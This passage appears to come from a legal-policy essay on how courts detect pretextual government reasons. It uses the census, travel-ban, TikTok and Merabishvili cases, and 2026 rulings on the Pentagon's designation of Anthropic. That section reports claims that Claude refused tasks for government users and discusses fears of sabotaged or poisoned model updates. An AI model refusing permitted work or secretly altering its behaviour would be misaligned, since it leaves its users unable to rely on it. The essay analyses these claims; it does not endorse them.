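3. The director tried to get a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Justice Department. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither attempt worked.
4. Ross contacted the attorney general himself. Only then did the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division show any interest, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to its letter of request.
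5. The Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to provide the data. The Justice Department declined.

Roberts didn't think any single step was improper, since new officials arrive with preferences and look for support. But he wrote, quoting an earlier judge, that courts are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Taken together, the evidence convinced him that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived".

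Searching for a justification isn't always a sign of pretext. A minister who wants to stop dangerous AI models may ask her lawyers which statute allows it. She has a purpose, whereas Ross's staff were looking for one to justify a measure they had already chosen.

Roberts also held that asking about citizenship was a reasonable policy choice. The decision failed only because the reason Ross gave wasn't genuine, and Roberts never determined what the real reason was. This makes a pretext easier to prove, because a challenger who shows that the stated reason doesn't explain the decision doesn't also have to prove what the real reason was.

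Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. Roberts had accepted that officials often have unstated reasons and that these don't invalidate a decision. Thomas would therefore have found a pretext only if the stated reason "did not factor at all". He wrote that a suspicious judge could turn such facts into an "eye-catching conspiracy web" and predicted that opponents of future executive actions would do the same. Justice Samuel Alito, quoted by WRAL, thought judges had "no authority to stick [their] nose into" whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones.

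Thomas also pointed out that Ross changed his plan after hearing from the Census Bureau and decided to combine the question with existing government records. The change is only weak evidence of sincerity, because it concerns how Ross would collect the data, not why he wanted it. His warning about conspiracy webs is more serious.

Roberts chose a mild remedy, sending the decision back to the Commerce Department, which was free to try again. But the government had said it needed to finalize the questionnaire by the end of June, the legal news site SCOTUSblog noted on the day of the ruling. In July the administration gave up on adding the question, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) expected this to end the remaining lawsuits over it.

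### When a security reason survives

Roberts had reached a different result a year earlier, in a case with much more public evidence of a bad motive. As a candidate in December 2015, Donald Trump called for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". A week after his inauguration, he suspended entry from seven mostly Muslim countries. His adviser Rudy Giuliani said on television that Trump had first called it a "Muslim ban" and told him, "Show me the right way to do it legally." Giuliani said his group had focused on danger instead of religion. Trump later replaced this order with a second and then a third. The third followed a government review of how well other countries helped vet travelers.

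The U.S. Supreme Court (2018) upheld the third version of the travel ban by five votes to four in *Trump v. Hawaii*. Roberts took Trump's statements into account but asked only whether something other than hostility to Muslims could reasonably explain the policy. He thought security could. The listed countries held only 8% of the world's Muslims, and Congress or earlier administrations had already considered them security risks. Trump had removed three mostly Muslim countries from the list since January 2017, and the policy allowed exceptions and waivers.

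In *Trump v. Hawaii*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the travel policy "could have been taken by any other President". That doesn't answer the *Mt. Healthy* test, which asks whether this president would have adopted the policy without hostility toward Muslims. Roberts used a more lenient standard because American judges defer heavily to the president on immigration and national security. The ruling is therefore good authority that a security reason was plausible, but it is poor evidence that security was the real reason.

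The government's review could have been better evidence of the third order's purpose. If officials with no hostility to Muslims had freely examined every country and recommended these restrictions, the order might have had an honest origin even if the first didn't. The challengers said the result had been decided in advance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor doubted that the review was thorough because the final report was only 17 pages long, and Roberts replied that little can be learned from a page count. It would have been more useful to know whether the reviewers were free to recommend no restrictions.

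In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would effectively ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government openly gave two reasons for the law, that China could otherwise obtain data about 170 million American users and that it could secretly influence what they saw. The first reason has nothing to do with what anyone says on TikTok, but the second arguably does, and TikTok argued in court that the second reason tainted the whole law because Congress wouldn't have acted without it.

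The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*. It didn't decide which test applies to a law with one acceptable justification and one doubtful one. TikTok lost even under the counterfactual test it had proposed, because the justices thought Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. The House report dealt mostly with data, and no legislator seems to have disputed the risk. The justices added that they were "especially wary of parsing Congress's motives" when a law had so much support from both parties.

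This is good evidence that the worry about data was sincere, but weaker evidence that it was sufficient, because a legislator can accept that a risk is real without thinking it worth banning an app that half the country uses. The law's challengers also pointed to a provision that barred the app, once sold, from cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm that recommends videos, which looks like a rule about content. The justices answered that ByteDance used Americans' data to train the algorithm and had refused to stop sending the data to China. Given that explanation, the provision fits the data worry reasonably well.

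Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but was glad that his colleagues hadn't endorsed the second reason. He wrote that what the government calls "covert content manipulation", somebody else might call "editorial discretion". He also approved of their refusal to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see. Governments may want to defend AI measures with secret evidence too. Even if the evidence convinces a judge that a danger is real, the company can't check whether the officials had seen it when they decided.

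President Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, declined to enforce the law for months after the ruling. That is evidence about how seriously his administration took the data risk, but not about what motivated Congress in 2024.

### The predominant purpose in Europe

Under Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights, governments may restrict rights only for the purposes the Convention allows. The European Court of Human Rights set out its test for mixed purposes in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017).

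Ivane Merabishvili was Georgia's interior minister and, briefly, its prime minister. Prosecutors had him arrested in May 2013, after his party lost power, and his trial was still under way in December. He said that guards took him from his cell one night that month to see the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about a former prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts. The government denied that the meeting took place, but the judges believed Merabishvili. They accepted that the authorities had first detained him to investigate real charges. By December, however, the reasons for holding him had weakened, and the judges found by nine votes to eight that the main purpose of his detention had become to get this information.

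An undeclared purpose violates Article 18 only if it is the *predominant* one. The judges distinguished authorities who truly act for a permitted purpose while hoping for some other advantage from those who use a permitted purpose as a cover. They also held that challengers can rely on circumstantial evidence instead of direct proof, as in *Arlington Heights*.

"Predominant" is harder to apply than it sounds, because motives don't come with weights attached. The rule also gives different answers from the American ones. Suppose a regulator suspends a chatbot partly because it helps hackers and partly because the company's chief executive insulted him:

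| Rule | Either reason would have been enough | It took both, but safety mattered more | Safety played no part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mt. Healthy* | The suspension stands | It falls | It falls |
| *Department of Commerce* | It stands | It stands | The regulator has to decide again |
| *Trump v. Hawaii* | It stands | It stands | It stands if safety is a plausible reason |
| *Merabishvili* | It depends on which reason predominated | It stands | It falls |

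These rules come from different areas of law, so the regulator couldn't choose the most convenient one. *Trump v. Hawaii*, for instance, concerned foreigners' entry into the country. The middle column probably describes many real disputes. In that column, *Mt. Healthy* is the strictest rule, because it protects the company from a penalty it would have escaped if its chief executive had kept quiet.

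*Merabishvili* is also relevant to measures that stay in force over time, because their purpose can change. A regulator might suspend a model for an honest safety review, then keep the suspension in place after the review to make the company accept unrelated contract terms. A judge who looked only at the original order would miss the later purpose.

### Disguised restrictions on trade

Governments sometimes protect their own industries in the name of health. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let members restrict imports to protect human, animal or plant life, but not as a "disguised restriction on international trade".

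Australia, for example, banned imports of uncooked salmon, saying it wanted to keep out fish diseases. Canada challenged the ban and won in 1998. Australia was allowing imports of herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which were at least as likely to carry diseases. A draft Australian government report had recommended admitting some salmon, but the final version recommended keeping the ban. Australia also had no similarly strict controls on moving salmon within the country.

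Nobody had to find out what any Australian minister was thinking, because the WTO's appeal judges had explained in a 1996 dispute over Japan's alcohol taxes that one can usually detect protectionism from a measure's "design, the architecture, and the revealing structure". This approach works well for rules about AI trade. If a country bans foreign chatbots because they might leak personal data but lets domestic companies handle data the same way, the difference is good evidence of protectionism. The approach is less useful when an official punishes a single company, because a one-off order has little structure to examine.

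### Adding up the signs

Each kind of evidence has an innocent explanation, so a judge has to decide how much it should change her mind. A *likelihood ratio* expresses this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the stated reason is a pretext, divided by the probability of seeing it if the reason is sincere. Multiplying the earlier odds of pretext by this ratio gives the new odds.

Imagine that an agency suspends a chatbot and says that it helps hackers. Before looking at the details, a judge puts the odds that this is a pretext at 1 to 4, or 20%. She then learns that the agency consulted nobody, gave the company no warning and didn't run its usual tests. The frequencies here are invented:

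| Sign | Probability if a pretext | Probability if sincere | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability of pretext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No consultation | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| No warning | 50% | 25% | 2 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| No tests | 40% | 10% | 4 | 24 to 4 | 86% |

Multiplying the ratios like this is right only if the signs are independent, both among pretexts and among sincere measures. Within each group, an agency that skips one step must be no more likely to skip the others. That is doubtful here, because an agency in a hurry would skip all three. It might be rushing to punish the company before anybody could object, or because hackers were already using the chatbot.

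If haste explains all three signs, the judge has learned only that the agency was in a hurry. Suppose haste is four times as likely in a pretext as in a sincere measure. The probability of pretext then rises from 20% to 50%. If the company has to prove that a pretext is more likely than not, it wins at 86% but loses at 50%. So the judge needs to know why the agency hurried, and a fourth complaint about a skipped step wouldn't help her much.

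The absence of a sign of pretext is also evidence. If the agency had run its usual tests, the ratio for that fact would be 60% divided by 90%, or two thirds. If the signs are independent, this would lower the probability of pretext from 60% to 50%. A company's lawyers will naturally leave out such facts.

The weight that irregularities deserve also depends on how many kinds someone looked for. A lawyer with 12,000 pages of documents could look for fifty kinds. If each kind appears in one sincere decision in ten, an honest agency's decision will show about five of them. The lawyer could arrange those five to look like a conspiracy, as on the corkboard Justice Thomas described, so a judge should also ask about the 45 kinds that didn't appear.

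The census evidence stands up fairly well to this test. Thomas suggested an innocent common cause, which was that Ross wanted the question for several reasons, including voting rights. That would explain why Ross started early and why his staff approached several agencies. It doesn't explain well why nobody connected the question with voting rights at first, or why the Justice Department wouldn't discuss other ways to get the data it supposedly needed.

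### Groups and careful officials

A judge only needs to know whether enough legislators would have supported the measure without the hidden aim, which answers the objection from *O'Brien* that a legislature has no single mind. In *Arlington Heights*, Powell quoted an earlier opinion's statement that removing even a "subordinate" purpose may change how legislators decide.

Vote counts give a rough idea of how many people a hidden aim must have swayed to decide the outcome. If three of the six members who voted against the housing in Arlington Heights had voted the other way, the refusal would have failed. Defeating the TikTok law would have required 31 supporters to switch sides in the Senate, which passed it 79 to 18, or 144 in the House, which passed it 352 to 65. Evidence about three people could therefore settle the Arlington Heights case, but a few senators' remarks could hardly settle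 the TikTok case. Roberts noted in *Trump v. Hawaii* that speeches by individual legislators are among the least useful evidence even of what a law means.

Vote counts can also mislead, because a committee chair who decides which bills reach a vote may matter more than fifty members who would support any bill labeled as a child safety measure. When a law contains an odd provision, finding out who asked for it and whether the stated purpose can explain it may be more useful than counting votes.

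The other objection is that officials learn to hide their reasons. Trump described doing so in July 2016, when he said people had objected to the word "Muslim" and that he was now talking about "territory" instead.

Hiding a motive is hard, though. Ross's staff had to find another department willing to request the data, and their attempts left evidence. Hiding a motive also restricts what officials can do, because the measure has to look like something a sincere official would adopt. Trump's third order had more exceptions than a ban on Muslims would have had, and it didn't apply to most of the world's Muslims. People who are spared for this reason benefit, whatever the official wanted.

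Records that mention only safety will become weaker evidence of sincerity as officials get better at producing them. If every agency has lawyers who make sure that its emails mention only safety, such emails are about as likely in a pretext as in a sincere measure, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. An agency's treatment of similar companies and its decisions before the dispute are much harder to fake. Some officials will respond by writing nothing down. That can hurt their defense under *Mt. Healthy*, because they will have no records to prove that they would have taken the same action anyway.

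## Two rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 and reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's security reasons appeared to be a pretext. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its security concerns. The courts relied on much the same timeline but disagreed about what had caused the events.

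### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and fire on a target by itself. At first, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

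That fall, the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

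On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Later that month Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers began to cover the negotiations. When the two men met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the clause and threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or compel it to supply Claude.

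Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that depended on it six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Michael completed a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday.

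### Two laws about sabotage

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Judge Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit, because Congress allows no other |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
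| Advance notice to the company | Not part of the statute's procedure | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The same |

Congress passed the law that became § 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry left the military open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Congress enacted § 4713 in 2018.

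The wording of § 4713 helps the government more. A company that openly insists on a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary engaged in subversion, but it is a "person", and "manipulate", read broadly, could cover a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

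### Lin's evidence of pretext

Hegseth announced his decision on a Friday, and the memo justifying it followed the next business day. Before that, the government had only a vendor's report, dated February 26, which contained no evidence of the risk. The government argued that officials may prefer a result before they study a question, and cited a 2022 Supreme Court case about immigration. Lin answered that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. Michael was justifying a decision his superior had already made, like the staff who looked for a reason to ask about citizenship in the census.

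In court, the government also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei told employees that much of the Pentagon's messaging was "straight up lies". A news article about the memo came out on March 4, a day after the designation, and Lin found no sign that officials had known of the memo earlier.

The government's main reason also changed. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and he repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17. But Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it. By March 24 Michael was discussing only the risk of future updates. The government's lawyers later told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

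Michael may have believed in the danger when he wrote the memo, since Lin wrote of a "core misunderstanding" about how the technology works. But after Anthropic corrected the mistake, the department dropped that reason and kept the designation, which suggests the designation never depended on it.

Lin was also struck by how much the government still wanted to work with Anthropic. Hegseth had just threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

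Lin was right that officials don't behave this way toward a company they expect to poison its software. But they could behave this way if they feared that Anthropic's limits might leave the department without Claude during an operation. A new contract would have removed that problem, so Michael had good reason to keep negotiating. The government made this explanation harder to accept when it told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", because a new contract would not have prevented that.

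Choosing Michael to assess the risk was also irregular. The department's regulations assign that job to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, and Michael was the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. He explained that his office had taken over AI assessments after reorganizations in 2025. This is plausible, and he probably knew the company better than anyone in intelligence did. But nobody had amended the regulation, and Michael was a frustrated negotiator in the dispute, which made him badly placed to judge whether Anthropic was an enemy. One of his reasons for raising the risk level was that Anthropic had been acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

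The breadth of the orders is harder to explain innocently. Trump's order applied to agencies with no role in national security, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which stopped using Claude. Hegseth's order went further. Under its terms, a company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails. Anthropic expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

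The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's posted ban on doing business with Anthropic and argued that he couldn't have meant it literally. According to the law firm Wiley's update, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. That made the formal designation narrower than the post. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and contractors who read it had no reason to assume he meant something milder.

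### The duty to consider less intrusive measures

Section 3252 has its own necessity test. The secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they weren't reasonably available. Having to name the alternatives makes the determination harder to fake.

Hegseth's papers repeated the statutory phrase without discussing any alternative. The six identical notices he sent to congressional committees didn't contain the required discussion. Michael later declared that the department had considered less restrictive means, but he didn't say which. Lin concluded that Hegseth had merely asserted that there were no alternatives.

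The obvious alternative to the designation was to stop buying Claude, which Amodei had offered to make easier. The government replied that ending its own purchases wouldn't address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This was reasonable, since the department got Claude through other companies' platforms, but Michael hadn't raised it in his memo. Lin also noted that ordinary rules already stop contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a formally debarred company. Debarment would have taken longer because the company normally gets a chance to respond first.

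The department could instead have kept Claude for office work and removed it from combat systems, or kept using a version it had already tested and refused all updates. Comparing these options would have forced Hegseth to be specific about the danger. Refusing updates, for example, would protect against a poisoned future model but not against a model that already declines some military tasks.

The government argued that these omissions were harmless, partly because nobody could doubt Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action". Lin answered that better information might have changed his mind. The government's argument was also awkward in a dispute about pretext, because if nothing in a risk assessment could have changed Hegseth's decision, the assessment wasn't the reason for it.

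Haste could explain several of Lin's signs. Hegseth's staff had to produce the paperwork quickly after he publicly announced the result, which may explain the thin memo, its irregular author and the missing discussion of alternatives. But the reason for the hurry is unclear. The department had used Claude under the same two limits for about two years, and on March 5 its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove it, so the department could probably have spent another week on its reasons. The breadth of the orders and the friendly email of March 4 are more useful evidence, because haste doesn't explain either.

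### Hostile words and the federal employees' case

Lin also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. She relied heavily on what officials had written. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Both men accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private emails had been polite and Anthropic had offered to leave.

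The government could cite a recent precedent on such language. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Lin, considered a claim that an executive order retaliated against federal employees' unions. A sheet of talking points accompanying the order contained hostile remarks. The judges held that the remarks didn't prove retaliation, because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and the government would have issued it even without the hostility.

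Lin distinguished the union case on two grounds. In the Anthropic dispute, the hostile words were in the orders themselves, and she found no legitimate security reason for orders so broad. The first ground is weaker, because officials can keep insults out of an order and put them in a press release, so an insult's location is little evidence of whether hostility caused the measure. The second addresses the question that decided the union case, which was whether the government would have acted anyway.

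The government argued that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract term in private. Lin found that it hadn't proved this. The limits had existed for about two years, and nobody had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She accepted that the department could choose its AI supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

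### Why the D.C. Circuit found a security risk

In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, Judge Gregory Katsas focused on the possibility that Claude would fail to do what the military asked. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution" of general principles, which Amodei has said gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas noted that the company's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The department was therefore uncertain whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

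The worry that a tool might refuse an order is more convincing than the worry about sabotage. A commander can't base plans on such a tool, even if its makers are honest and well-meaning. This worry doesn't depend on Anthropic having secret access to the department's systems, so Anthropic's evidence that it had none doesn't answer it.

Lin described some of the same facts differently. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025, it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also wrote that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation. Anthropic took no action to stop it, and before the designation Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection. Michael didn't record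 whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical.

The two disputed limits were also separate from the training that makes Claude refuse requests. They were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. Deleting them would have settled what the department was allowed to do with Claude but wouldn't have changed how Claude behaved. If refusals were the main danger, the department needed to test the military version or get a differently trained model at least as much as it needed a new clause. Still, the limits could cause trouble by themselves, because a contractor might hesitate to use Claude in an operation that seemed close to one of them.

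The majority's concern about unpredictability was too general to single out Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The department's distrust set Anthropic apart, and the judges suggested that this distrust counted too. The source of the distrust therefore matters, because a supplier that reserves a right to object may be less dependable in a war, while criticizing the government in a newspaper doesn't make it less so.

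The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about procedure, finding that the department had promptly notified the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to contest them. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief that it had received the notice on March 4 but the formal determination only on March 19, ten days after it sued. Lin had required notice and a chance to reply before such a penalty, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. A later hearing is less likely to correct such a mistake, since officials who have publicly denounced a company will find it harder to admit an error.

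### Speech or refusal?

Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company. But he found that the speech hadn't caused the exclusion. Most of his argument, which Reason printed at length, was about timing:

1. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept hiring it.
2. Amodei published his essay in January 2026, and the department kept negotiating.
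3. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic finally refused the contract term.
4. The refusal therefore caused the exclusion.

Lin used the same method but reached the opposite conclusion, that the publicity had caused the penalties. Anthropic had kept its two limits for about two years and had received clearances and praise. Officials raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the press had reported the dispute, and they acted the day after Amodei's public statement.

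Katsas's history shows that advocacy alone hadn't been enough to prompt the designation. Keeping the limits hadn't been enough either, according to Lin's history, while nobody was demanding their removal. Neither history explains whether the final refusal or the public criticism mattered in late February, because Amodei's statement on February 26 was both. Answering that would require knowing what Hegseth would have done about a quiet refusal.

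Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence on that point, and it favors Katsas. Two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic and shut it out of other agencies if it didn't accept the clause. He didn't make the threat depend on whether the company kept quiet. Lin could reply that newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, so Hegseth may already have been angry about the publicity. Michael's memo supports her, because he listed the company's statements to the press among his reasons. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults because he thought such rhetoric was seldom a sound basis for judging executive action and that Hegseth's post was mainly about the contract.

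The burden of proof matters when the evidence is this mixed. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, while Lin shifted the burden to the government, as in *Mt. Healthy*. A judge who couldn't decide whether the government would have excluded Anthropic if it had refused quietly might rule for the government under Katsas's approach and for Anthropic under Lin's.

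But even if Katsas was right about the speech, the security reason could still have been a pretext. If Hegseth didn't care what Anthropic told the newspapers and used the designation only to force it to sign, he would have been using a law against sabotage as leverage in a contract negotiation. Katsas's best answer is that the refusal itself created the risk, because it left the military unsure whether it could rely on Claude. That is a reasonable defense of removing Claude from military systems, but it does little to justify stopping a housing regulator from using it.

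### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that § 4713 didn't authorize the action against Anthropic, so she didn't need to decide whether it was also retaliation, according to Eugene Volokh in Reason.

At the hearing, she said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Law & Crime reported that she thought words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" required a bad actor, and that she asked Anthropic's lawyer whether there was any evidence that the company was one.

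The dispute is partly about what "otherwise manipulate" means in a statute that also covers people who sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or extract data. On its own, "manipulate" could describe almost any deliberate influence on how a product works, but alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" it more naturally means secretly interfering with somebody's system. The broad reading would cover many suppliers, since every AI company decides what its models will refuse to do.

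Henderson's approach also avoids the hardest question in the case, which is whether Hegseth was angry about a speech or a contract. If the law covers only hostile interference, a judge can reject the designation for lack of any evidence of hostility.

### Why the outcomes differ

The statutes explain part of the difference between the rulings. The government emphasized this in early September, when it told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" and that Lin's ruling on one didn't undermine the other, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

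The breadth of what each court reviewed probably matters as much. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency, Hegseth's ban on commercial ties and the § 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713, which kept Claude out of the department's own supply chain. Much of Lin's best evidence that officials wanted to punish Anthropic came from the wider orders, and without them the exclusion looks like a customer dropping a supplier.

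Even the narrow exclusion was an unusual way to drop a supplier, though. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the department had used a rarely invoked security statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

The courts also deferred to the military to different degrees. In April the same D.C. Circuit panel had refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. It accepted that Anthropic might suffer irreparable financial harm, but it didn't want to make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war (order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Lin accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security, but not on the meaning of the First Amendment. At her hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he declined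 to answer yes or no.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, defended the Pentagon after Lin's ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with her that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security", but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. In his view, companies are free to criticize the government and decline its business, but the department must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on.

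Thayer's point about uncertainty is sound and close to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. But Lin had already allowed for it by leaving the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Thayer also assumes that Anthropic could decline the government's business, but Hegseth had threatened to force the company to keep working with the department, even after it offered to help the department stop using Claude.

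### Where the cases stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor.

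In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, which blocked the measures while the case continued. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary order, so the government would have to overturn Lin's August judgment to restore the wider measures. Lin refused to delay her new order by even seven days, noting that the government had complied with the earlier one for more than five months without identifying any harm.

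If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under § 4713, but it can't enforce the § 3252 designation or bar its contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. Other agencies can buy Claude or drop it for their own lawful reasons.

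## When the harm could be catastrophic and the evidence is thin

In 1991, when climate science was less settled than it is now, Vanuatu's UN ambassador told negotiators that small island states couldn't wait for conclusive proof. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he said, in a speech quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). The same argument is the strongest objection to testing AI safety measures by their fit. The UN Human Rights Committee wants a "direct and immediate connection" between speech and harm, and Justice Scalia rejected California's video game law because its proof was ambiguous. But until an AI model helps to cause an epidemic or escapes human control, nobody can offer more than ambiguous proof that one will. A judge who insists on better proof will reject every precaution, even a sound one, against a disaster that has never happened.

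Dropping the demand for evidence causes the opposite problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight lives, and an official who also counts future generations can make the figure as large as she likes. If a large enough imagined harm can make up for any lack of evidence, officials can use catastrophe as a pretext for any measure. With human extinction at stake, a judge who used the formula given earlier would rarely strike a measure down, because she could hardly ever be sure enough that the safety reason was a pretext.

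### Precaution with conditions

In the best-known version of the *precautionary principle*, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle lets officials act on thin evidence but doesn't specify how far they may go.

The EU's executive body tried to set limits in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It wanted governments to be able to act early, but it also worried that they would use precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism". Officials should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, including what scientists don't know. Any measure they then adopt should meet six conditions:

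- It is proportional to the level of protection they have chosen.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with what they already do about similar, better-understood risks.
- They have examined the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including those that aren't economic.
- They review it as the science develops.
- It can make somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence.

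The Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response to a risk. In other cases a research project or a recommendation may be enough, or it may be right to do nothing.

The last two conditions are especially useful for detecting a pretext. A government that acts on thin evidence because it is worried should want better evidence. Under the World Trade Organization agreement that Australia broke with its salmon ban, a member may act on insufficient evidence only provisionally and must look for more. An official who really wants control has an interest in not looking, because a reassuring study would take away his excuse. If a regulator suspends a model over a suspected danger and then won't let anyone test for that danger, people have reason to doubt his motives. He might fear that the test results would help attackers, but he could still let a few vetted researchers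 run the tests.

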